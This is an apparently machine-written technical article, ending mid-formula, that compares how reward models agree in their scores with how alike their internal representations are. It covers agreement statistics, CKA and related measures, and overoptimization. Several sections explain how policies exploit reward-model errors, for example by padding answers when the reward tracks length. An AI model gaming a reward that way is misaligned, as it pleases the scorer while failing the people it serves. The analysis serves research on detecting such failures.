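# Behavioral agreement versus internal geometric similarity between reward models

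## What does it mean for two reward models to agree?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure that turns a language model trained to predict text into one that follows instructions. People cannot grade every answer produced during training, so the reward model does the grading. Two reward models built for the same job may give the same answers high scores on a test set but compute those scores differently. Behavioral agreement is the match between their outputs, and internal geometric similarity is the match between the patterns of activations inside them.

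### Training on preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The label usually comes from a human annotator and sometimes from another language model. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who could not put a number on an answer can often still pick the safer or more accurate of two. The choice of pairs limits what the reward model can learn. If every rejected answer is plainly bad, the data carry information about format and refusals but little about subtle differences in truthfulness.

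To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂ it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

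loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

A pair contributes a loss of 0.13 when the preferred answer scores two points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding a constant c(x), which may vary from prompt to prompt, to every score for prompt x does not change that difference, since (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. The probability, the loss and the winner of every pair therefore do not change either. This makes the zero point of a reward model arbitrary for each prompt, as Zhao notes, so raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. One could give an answer 3 and the other 300 without any disagreement. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each of their reward models so that the starting policy's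 answers averaged zero before they compared scores.

Most reward models begin as a pretrained language model, the base model, to which developers attach a reward head. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the default design. The network processes the prompt and the answer together, and its last layer yields a vector h at the final token. A linear layer turns that vector into the score:

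r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. When two answers are compared, b cancels and the gap between their scores is w·(h₁ − h₂), which depends on how far the two vectors differ along a single direction, w. Two answers whose vectors match along w receive the same score, even if they are far apart in every other direction.

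The vector h is a representation, the list of activations the network computes for an input at a given layer. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) collect the representations of many inputs in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. The distances and angles among the rows make up the model's internal geometry, and measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) score the similarity of two such geometries from 0 to 1.

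### Three levels of comparison

The coarsest way to compare two reward models is by their pairwise agreement, the share of answer pairs in which both models score the same answer higher. Computing it requires no labels because it doesn't depend on which answer is right.

A finer comparison covers the full score function, which gives a value r(x, y) for every possible answer, including those outside any test set. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 rank three answers in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 30, but the second set puts the third answer much further ahead. These gaps matter in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce.

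Two reward models with identical final representations and identical reward heads give identical scores, and therefore pick identical winners. But models can also pick the same winners with different scores, or compute the same scores from different representations and heads. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) illustrate this in *Beyond accuracy* with sorting algorithms. Quicksort and Mergesort return the same sorted list for every input but use different procedures. Klabunde and colleagues draw the same conclusion for neural networks, and add that high agreement on a set of inputs may merely reflect easy inputs. Unusual inputs tend to reveal differences that don't show up on easy ones.

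### Equal accuracy is not agreement

Developers mostly evaluate reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs on which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Accuracy on real human preferences is often modest. *DualEval* (2026) scored a proprietary and a public reward model on the same pairs in four domains. Across those domains, accuracy ranged from 72% to 88% for the proprietary model and from 57% to 71% for the public one.

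Two reward models' accuracies don't determine how often they agree. Suppose each model is right on 70 of 100 pairs. If they fail on the same 30 pairs, they agree on all 100, because each pair has only one wrong answer. If they fail on entirely different pairs, they disagree on 60 and agree on 40. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree on 58% of the pairs.

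If two reward models have accuracies p and q, their agreement can range from |p + q − 1| to 1 − |p − q|. If their errors are independent, it is expected to be pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a study of compressed language models, derives the corresponding bounds for the share of items that two models both get right, which is between 40% and 70% when each model is 70% accurate. The maximum agreement falls as the gap between the two accuracies grows. On the mathematics pairs in *DualEval*, the two models scored 87.5% and 70.8%, so they could have agreed on at most about 83% of the pairs.

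A raw agreement figure is hard to interpret for the opposite reason too: good models must agree often, simply because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from research on human raters, corrects for this. Geirhos and colleagues compute it as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is the figure for independent errors. Kappa is 1 for models with identical errors and 0 for models whose errors overlap no more than chance predicts. For the two models with 70% accuracy it drops to −0.43 if they never fail on the same pair. The table applies the formula to pairs of equally accurate models and shows how much the meaning of 85% agreement depends on accuracy.

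| Accuracy of each model | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement with independent errors | Kappa if they agree on 85% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 52% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 0.64 |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 0.17 |

Two models that agree on 85% of pairs share most of their mistakes if each is 60% accurate, but few if each is 90% accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which applies kappa to vision models, similarly describes raw overlap as mostly reflecting accuracy and kappa as isolating which items a model fails.

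In a second version of kappa, Klabunde and colleagues calculate expected agreement from how often each model predicts each class, without reference to correct labels. If the order of the two answers in a pair is random, expected agreement is 50%, and the models that agree on 58% of pairs get a kappa of 0.16 instead of 0. The version based on accuracy suits reward models better, because two models that are both right more than half the time will agree on more than half of pairs even when their mistakes are unrelated.

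Geirhos and colleagues applied their version to image classifiers and people. Convolutional networks of different designs made errors that were more alike than those of two people, while the overlap between networks and people was close to chance on two of three kinds of altered image. They take chance-level overlap in errors to rule out a shared strategy, but shared errors do not establish one, as in the sorting example.

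Preference datasets usually hold a single pair of answers per prompt. When there are many answers to one prompt, rank correlation measures agreement more fully. Kendall's tau is the number of answer pairs that two models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties it equals twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so it runs from −1 to 1. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used it to check that the reward models in a group were distinct, with 100 sampled answers to each of 50 prompts. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found a mean tau of 0.55 between pairs of different reward models, which corresponds to the same order on roughly 78% of pairs. Reward models with similar training objectives are evidently not interchangeable, even when only their rankings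 are compared. The mean tau between the models and human rankings was 0.29.

### Optimizing a policy against a reward model

Developers build reward models in order to change another model, the policy, which writes the answers. There are two common ways to do it.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change, but the selected answers follow a new distribution. KL divergence measures how far this distribution is from the policy's original one by averaging, over answers from the new distribution, the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 for n = 4, 4.5 for n = 256 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The bound depends only on n, so *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats all reward models as facing the same optimization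 pressure at a given n. Only the order of the scores affects which answer is kept, so three answers scored 1, 2 and 3 yield the same pick as they would if scored 1, 2 and 30.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the weights toward answers with higher scores. The usual objective is to maximize

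E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers, and β sets the price of moving away from the starting policy. As Zhao explains, the penalty keeps the policy near answers on which the reward model had training data, and without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The size of the score gaps matters under this objective, since a large gap can pay for a large move (the exact optimum reweights the starting policy exponentially by score).

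KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to degrade it. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning also didn't measurably improve true quality at a given divergence. The penalty acted much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

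Both methods select for high scores, which makes the optimized policy's answers differ from those in the test set. Benchmarks contain fixed pairs of answers, often from other models, while during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the current policy's answers. Razin and colleagues caution that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the two sets of answers differ substantially. Strong optimization makes the mismatch worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that it pushes the policy toward outputs of a kind that the reward model's training data barely covered.

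A test set may provide little information about those regions. Best-of-256 draws mostly on the top fraction of a percent of the reward model's ranking. In a test set of 1,000 pairs sampled from the starting policy, only about eight of the 2,000 answers would fall in the top 1/256. Or suppose two reward models rank 100 answers to one prompt identically, except that the second moves the first's 50th-place answer to the top. This reverses 49 of the 4,950 pairs, so agreement is 99% and Kendall's tau is 0.98. Yet best-of-n over the whole set, using the second model, returns the answer that the first ranks 50th.

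*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, partly addresses this problem with a stricter score. A model passes an item only if it ranks the preferred answer above all three rejected ones. Each item therefore has four candidates, which is still far fewer than 256.

### Gold reward and overoptimization

To find out whether optimization has improved the answers, researchers need a standard other than the reward model in use. Collecting enough human labels is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. Its score, the gold reward, counts as the truth within the experiment. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (proxies) of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.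 Overoptimization is the stage in which further optimization raises the proxy's score while the gold reward stalls or drops.

For best-of-n, they fitted the gain in gold reward with the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000.

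*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with only five possible outputs, small enough to compute exactly. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. As optimization against this proxy gets stronger, the true reward rises to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. A second proxy has the same maximum error, 0.9, but it most overrates an output that is already common under the starting policy. Pairs sampled from that policy would quickly expose the second proxy's error but would seldom include the outputs that expose the first's.

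Two reward models can agree almost perfectly on common answers but give conflicting scores to rare ones. Their internal representations might show this difference before any policy is optimized against them. To find out, we need to know when reward models that rank the same held-out pairs alike compute their scores from different representations, how to measure that difference, and whether it predicts that policies optimized against the two models will diverge.

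## How is the similarity of two models' internal representations measured?

To compare two reward models' internal representations, researchers run both models on the same n inputs and record the activations at a chosen layer in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A similarity measure reduces the two matrices to a single number. Measures differ mainly in which changes to the activations leave that number unchanged.

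### Why neurons can't be compared one by one

Neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output of the network unchanged, and random initialization largely determines which neuron has which role. The two networks may also have different numbers of neurons.

A reward model's last-layer representations can change in even more ways without affecting its scores. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every representation h with Ah can change every coordinate of h, but also replacing the reward head's weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw cancels the effect on every score.

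Rotations, including reflections and reorderings of the neurons, preserve all distances and angles between representations. Uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same factor. A general invertible linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes both distances and angles.

Researchers disagree about which of these changes should affect a similarity measure. Klabunde and colleagues recount the argument that no invertible linear map should affect it, because the next linear layer could undo the map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that such maps affect training. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns next. The first argument is strong for a finished reward model, since only its scores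 matter, but the objection becomes stronger if developers plan to keep training the model.

### The main measures

| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores uniform scaling? | Ignores any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis (with Pearson correlation) | No | Yes | No |
| Canonical correlation analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only after normalization | No |
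| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stitching with a linear layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two models without matching their neurons. Within each model, researchers compute how similar the activation vectors are for every pair of inputs, which gives an n × n matrix for n inputs. They then correlate the entries below the diagonal of one matrix (499,500 entries for 1,000 inputs) with the corresponding entries of the other.

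Whether RSA ignores rotation depends on how researchers compare the activation vectors. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distances. But the original version of RSA uses Pearson correlation, which subtracts each vector's average over neurons, and rotation changes that average. A rotated copy of a reward model can therefore look different from the original model under this version, even though both give exactly the same scores.

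Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly over the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either model's representation doesn't change the result. This makes CCA attractive for reward models because a new reward head could compensate for any such map.

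Because of this invariance, CCA needs many inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this invariance gives the same result for all full-rank representations that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 4,096 neurons and 2,000 answers as inputs, CCA would give even unrelated models a perfect similarity score. Two variants are intended to reduce the influence of noise. SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

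Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random initialization. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same depth. It was in 1.4% to 15.1% of cases with CCA and its variants, and in 99.3% with linear CKA. The measures differed much less on transformers, the architecture behind language models, where all of them did reasonably well.

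Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

min over rotations Q of ‖XQ − Y‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A reward model and its rotated copy have distance zero. A copy in which one direction is twice as long does not, even if its reward head compensates exactly. The raw distance is also hard to interpret, because, as Klabunde and colleagues show, it grows with the number of neurons even for unrelated random matrices.

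### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the most common measure in this literature. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F).

The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract from each column of X and Y its average over the inputs.
2. Multiply every column of X with every column of Y, entry by entry, and sum over the inputs. The results form the matrix XᵀY. Square its entries and add them up.
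3. Divide by the same kind of quantity for each model on its own, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

The numerator can also be written as a sum over pairs of inputs i and j:

‖XᵀY‖_F² = Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ.

The matrix XXᵀ holds the similarity of every pair of inputs in the first model, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, so it is closely related to RSA.

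Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions that account for successively less of the variance in the activations:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²).

Here λᵢ is proportional to the variance of X along its i-th component, and uᵢ is a unit vector giving each input's position along that component. The symbols μⱼ and vⱼ mean the same for Y. CKA weights each match between components by the product of their variances, so it mostly reflects the few components with the largest variance.

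The direction w that a reward head uses may have low variance. Suppose each of two reward models has only two components. The larger one, with variance 10, tracks the topic of the prompt and is the same in both models. The smaller one, with variance 1, determines the score and is uncorrelated between them. CKA is then 100/101, or about 0.99, although the scores are unrelated. In practice, the problem is less serious when more of the variance lies along w, and training on preferences may well increase the variance in that direction.

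Two reward models can also have low CKA but give identical scores. For example, if a representation has 100 uncorrelated components of equal variance and one of them is multiplied by 100, CKA between the original and the rescaled copy is about 0.10. The reward head can still restore every score by dividing that component's weight by 100. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero.

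Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much CKA can miss in a real network. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different random seeds. As they deleted components, they also measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify a sentence's sentiment from the remaining ones, where guessing gives 50%.

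| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

A reward direction among the smaller components could therefore change a great deal without a noticeable effect on CKA.

CKA also differs from measures of local geometry, such as nearest-neighbor overlap, which checks whether each input has the same closest neighbors in both models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two representations can have a low CKA even when they rank all distances between inputs identically, and so agree on every neighbor. This can happen because one representation stretches long distances relative to short ones.

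### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network's activations can replace another's. Researchers feed the output of the first network's lower layers into the second network's upper layers through a small connecting layer, and train only that layer. If the combined network performs about as well as the second did alone, the first network's activations contain the information the upper layers need, in a form the connecting layer can translate.

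Stitching at the final layer of a reward model reveals little about the second model. A linear connecting layer followed by the second model's reward head is equivalent to a new linear head on the first model's representation, so success would show only that some direction in that representation predicts the labels. Stitching at earlier layers is more informative because it keeps part of the second model's own computation. Stitching also takes more computation than the other measures, and Klabunde and colleagues note that training the connecting layer adds randomness to the result.

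Stitching and CKA can give conflicting results. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) followed an image-segmentation network as it learned new classes and forgot old ones. In the later part of the network, CKA showed only a minor change, but stitching showed a severe loss of function. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also found that a variant of CKA could differ considerably from stitching results on image classifiers, and said that CKA values have no intuitive meaning.

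### Do similarity scores track behavior?

Klabunde and colleagues conclude from their survey that measures of representations and measures of outputs need not correlate. The one inference they allow is that if two models' outputs differ substantially, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone explains the difference. This exception can easily apply to reward models, where the final layer is the reward head, because two different heads can rank answers differently from identical representations.

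The survey also describes how easily CKA can be manipulated. Researchers took two identical representations and moved the vector of a single input far away in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate. A later benchmark tested more than 20 measures on vision, text and graph models, and none was consistently the best at tracking differences in accuracy or predictions.

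Ding and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the case of two reward models with equal test accuracy. They used 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned from one base model, with different random seeds, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on a set of trick sentences ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues took the model that did best on the trick sentences and measured how far the others' representations of ordinary sentences were from its own. The rank correlation between these distances and the gaps in accuracy on the trick sentences was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for PWCCA.

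This is encouraging, because the measures detected a difference in behavior without access to the inputs that expose it. But the result didn't hold in harder cases. For 100 smaller BERT models that also differed in their pretraining seed, the correlations were 0.20 to 0.24 on a test with antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 on a test with numbers. For image classifiers on corrupted images, they were about 0.05. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these tests, or that two sources of random variation are harder to account for than one.

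In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied embedding models that perform alike. An embedding model turns a text into a vector for search and comparison. The researchers built pairs of these models with identical training, starting one from an ordinary language model and the other from the same model after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In the pair they analyzed most closely, the models scored 46.19 and 46.25 on a multilingual benchmark, 45.47 and 45.87 on code, and 9.02 and 9.47 on retrieval that requires reasoning.

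This pair also had similar global geometry. Its linear CKA was high, and a linear classifier trained on one model's activations worked well on the other's. But the models differed in local geometry. On average, they shared roughly three of five nearest neighbors, an overlap of 0.45 when measured as a share of all the neighbors on either model's list. Further training brought the global geometries closer together but did not restore the shared neighborhoods. The models therefore differed substantially internally despite equal benchmark scores and a high CKA.

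In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Averaged over 91 pairs of models, CKA was 0.897 on problems that most models failed and 0.830 on those that most solved. Mathematics was an exception: CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. CKA was also higher where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906).

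The comparison of same and different answers is weak evidence, because the groups of problems varied in size and standard CKA is higher for smaller groups. Another of Usama and Chang's comparisons avoids this bias because it uses the same problems throughout. They split each network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models encoded the questions in similar ways and diverged as they computed an answer.

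They also tested whether the models use their shared information. A classifier trained to predict one model's correctness from its activations reached 66% accuracy on other models, slightly above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. Two reward models could likewise share information about an answer that neither reward head uses.

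### Choices that change the result

The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 shows that measured similarity depends heavily on the layer. Comparing two reward models at a middle layer would mostly capture how they encode text. The last layer is the natural choice for questions about scores, because the reward head computes the score from that layer's output.

Token position matters for the same reason. Usama and Chang used the last token of the input, while Chan and colleagues used every token. Since a reward head usually reads only the final token, averaging over all tokens brings in activations that don't directly enter the score. Prompt tokens are especially uninformative because most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at these tokens are identical for both answers in a preference pair.

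The probe inputs, the texts on which researchers compare the models, also affect the result. *Contravariance Theory* stresses that a CKA score covers only the inputs in the sample. The score can also be misleading if features occur together in those inputs. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of two image models, one relying on hair and the other on eyes. Hair and eyes nearly always appear together in photographs of faces, so CKA overstates the models' similarity. CKA could also overstate the similarity of two reward models if one relied on length and the other on accuracy, and the longer answers in the sample were also the more accurate ones.

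If the probe inputs are preference data covering many prompts, much of the variation among representations comes from the prompts' topics. Computing CKA on the differences h₁ − h₂ between the representations of two answers to the same prompt removes what the answers share and brings the measure closer to what the reward head compares.

Small samples inflate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. For two noise matrices with n inputs and p neurons each, the expected value is roughly p/(n + p). With 4,096 neurons, this gives 0.95 for 200 inputs and 0.29 for 10,000. The bias is smaller for real activations because they are correlated across neurons, but it may still have raised the CKA values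 for hard and easy problems in Usama and Chang's study, where each group had just over 200 problems. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this and can take values from −1 to 1.

Scores can also vary from sample to sample. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between image models was stable with samples of 10,000 images. A version of CKA that emphasizes close neighbors still varied somewhat more, even with 30,000 images.

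A similarity score means little without a baseline. Usama and Chang found a mean CKA of 0.864 between untrained networks with random weights, compared with 0.612 between the trained ones, so a high value can come from the architecture alone. A score can also reflect how the models are related, since *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) found that model family and release date had the most influence on how similarly language models represent linguistic features.

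Two reward models fine-tuned from the same base model start with identical representations and a CKA of exactly 1, so a high CKA after fine-tuning may show only that neither has changed much. Comparing each reward model with the base model helps to show whether they changed little or changed in similar ways. If two reward models have a CKA of 0.95 with each other and each also has a CKA of 0.95 with the base model, they may have learned little in common. If each instead has a CKA of only 0.70 with the base model, fine-tuning has probably changed both in similar ways.

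## Can reward models rank alike and differ inside, or match inside and score differently?

Both are possible, as an example with two features shows. Suppose every answer has a quality q and a length l, each measured from its average. In the preference data, l always equals q, and annotators always prefer the answer with higher q. Now take three reward models.

| Model | Representation h | Reward head w | Score |
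|---|---|---|---|
| A | (q, l) | (1, 0) | q |
| B | (q, l) | (0, 1) | l |
| C | (q, 10l) | (1, 0) | q |

Since l equals q throughout the preference data, each answer in it gets the same score from all three models. The models therefore rank every pair the same way, and testing on more held-out pairs from the same source would not distinguish them.

A policy, however, can pad an answer with repetition, which raises its length l without changing its quality q. Models A and C give the padded answer the same score as the original, while model B gives it a higher one. Best-of-n sampling with B therefore selects the most padded answer, and reinforcement learning against B trains the policy to pad.

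To compare the three geometries, take four probe answers at (q, l) = (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

| Pair | Same score for every answer? | CKA on the preference data | CKA on the probe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | Yes | 1 | 0.71 |
| B and C | No | 1 | 0.71 |

Linear CKA between A and C is (4² + 40²) / (√(4² + 4²) · √(4² + 400²)) ≈ 0.71. The two models with perfect CKA diverge under optimization, while one of the pairs with the lower value is just two ways of writing the same function.

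On the preference data alone, CKA is 1 for every pair of models, because all the answers lie on a line, (q, q) in models A and B and (q, 10q) in model C, and uniform scaling along a line doesn't affect CKA. Measuring CKA only on inputs from the training distribution would therefore miss both the harmless difference and the dangerous one.

CCA is unaffected by invertible linear maps, so it correctly gives A and C a perfect score. But no measure that uses only the representations can distinguish A from B, because their representations are identical. A and B differ only in the reward head, yet their scores on the probe answers have zero correlation. Of the six pairs of probe answers, A and B favor the same answer in one and opposite answers in another. In each of the other four, one of the two models gives a tie.

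### Harmless and consequential differences

Models A and C differ by an invertible linear map that the reward head compensates for, so their scores match even on answers that no policy has produced yet. The difference is harmless because any method that optimizes a policy using only the scores will give the same result with either model.

The internal difference can start to matter if developers keep training the reward models. The gradient for the weight on length is ten times as large in model C as in model A, and the head multiplies that weight by a feature that is also ten times as large. One gradient step on the head therefore changes C's score for length 100 times as much as A's. If length matters in the new preference data, two models that had computed the same function could quickly start to score responses differently.

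The difference between A and B is consequential because their agreement depends on the data. They match on the line l = q and nowhere else. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, analyze a general version of this situation. They treat each answer to a prompt as a vector y in a space with d dimensions and assume that the true reward and the learned reward are both linear:

r*(y) = θ*·y and r̂(y) = θ̂·y.

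The two rewards agree on a subspace V with far fewer than d dimensions, but they can differ by any amount in directions perpendicular to V. The true reward depends only on the part of y that lies in V, so everything the learned reward adds outside V is error.

Yu and colleagues then calculate what this error costs in best-of-n sampling, if the policy's answers follow a Gaussian distribution centered at zero. Let s be the standard deviation of the true reward over these answers, and t the standard deviation of the part of the learned reward that comes from outside V. Selecting with the learned reward loses this share of the gain that the true reward would have achieved:

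1 − 1 / √(1 + t²/s²).

The loss is 29% if t equals s and 68% if t is three times s. Accuracy on preference pairs inside V does not measure t, so two reward heads on the same representation could both rank every such pair correctly, yet one could lose none of the gain while the other loses most of it.

The linear form suits reward models because the usual reward head is linear in the last representation. The other assumptions are stronger. The proof requires that, among the policy's answers, features inside V be uncorrelated with features outside it. This would fail if, for example, the policy's longer answers also tended to be better. The three-model example also violates the assumption that the true reward depends only on V, because when l and q differ, an answer's position along the line l = q does not determine its quality.

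If two linear scores are jointly Gaussian, selecting answers by one score gives a fraction of the possible gain in the other equal to their correlation. If q and l are independent in the policy's answers, the scores from models A and B have zero correlation, so selecting with B does not improve quality for any n.

In this setting, the true reward never falls as n grows. The best possible gain rises roughly as √(2 log n), and selecting with the learned reward achieves a fixed fraction of it. Real reward models do worse. When Yu and colleagues used one to select answers to grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. Errors on extreme answers must therefore be larger than a linear Gaussian model allows.

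Training on more data of the same kind doesn't correct the errors outside V. In a linear model, each gradient step moves the weights along the representations in the training data, so the component of the weights perpendicular to V keeps its initial value. Yu and colleagues use this to detect unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden activations on typical answers. A large prediction error on a new answer indicates that the answer lies outside the region the network has learned, and they subtract this error from the reward.

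With this penalty, accuracy on the math problems at n = 512 rose to 81.1%. Choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward, gave 80.3%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding unusual answers. Using the reward model's own activations was also important, since accuracy at n = 512 reached at most 74.9% when the small network learned to predict the output of a random network instead. An answer's position in the internal geometry can thus indicate where two heads could score answers differently, but not whether they do.

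### When do matching outputs force matching representations?

Without further assumptions, they don't. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out in full for two-layer linear networks, which compute

ŷ = W₂W₁x, with hidden representation h = W₁x.

Braun and colleagues derived every setting of the weights that achieves the lowest possible squared error on the training data. Among these solutions, the hidden layer can differ by any invertible map that the output weights undo. It can also carry or omit information about the input that the task doesn't require. And if the training inputs never vary in some direction, the data don't constrain how the first layer treats that direction. Together these freedoms make the hidden geometry almost arbitrary. In one demonstration, they chose weights that arranged the hidden representations of the training items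 in the shape of an elephant, and the outputs remained optimal.

Some additional requirements make the geometry unique. Among the optimal solutions, all those with the smallest weights share one matrix of similarities between inputs. The same holds for solutions that minimize the combined size of the hidden representations and the output weights, which are also the most robust to random noise in the weights. Networks that have low error on new data, or that are robust to noise in the inputs, can still have many different geometries.

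In a reward model, which has a single output, the unique geometry produced by the smallest possible weights would be a hidden layer that varies along only one direction. The similarity of two inputs would then be proportional to the product of their scores. CKA between two such models would equal the squared correlation of their scores, so comparing their geometries would give no information beyond comparing their outputs.

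Actual reward models are probably far from this extreme. They are deep, nonlinear networks. Developers start with a language model whose representations support predictions about tens of thousands of tokens, then train it briefly with the Bradley-Terry loss. The uniqueness results therefore don't apply to them. The negative result still applies at the last layer, where the reward head can undo any invertible map.

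Braun and colleagues also changed the hidden activations of a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits without changing its predicted class for any training image. They arranged the activations for 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants. Other changes, such as adding hidden neurons that no later layer uses, preserved the network's output for every possible input but produced a similarity matrix unrelated to the task.

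This freedom undermines comparisons between networks. In simulations with linear networks, Braun and colleagues tested how well linear regression could predict one network's representation from another's. The result depended mainly on whether the two solutions were economical, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

Stronger guarantees exist for models with many outputs. Identifiability theory studies how far a model's outputs determine its internals. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, apply it to models of the form

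p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)),

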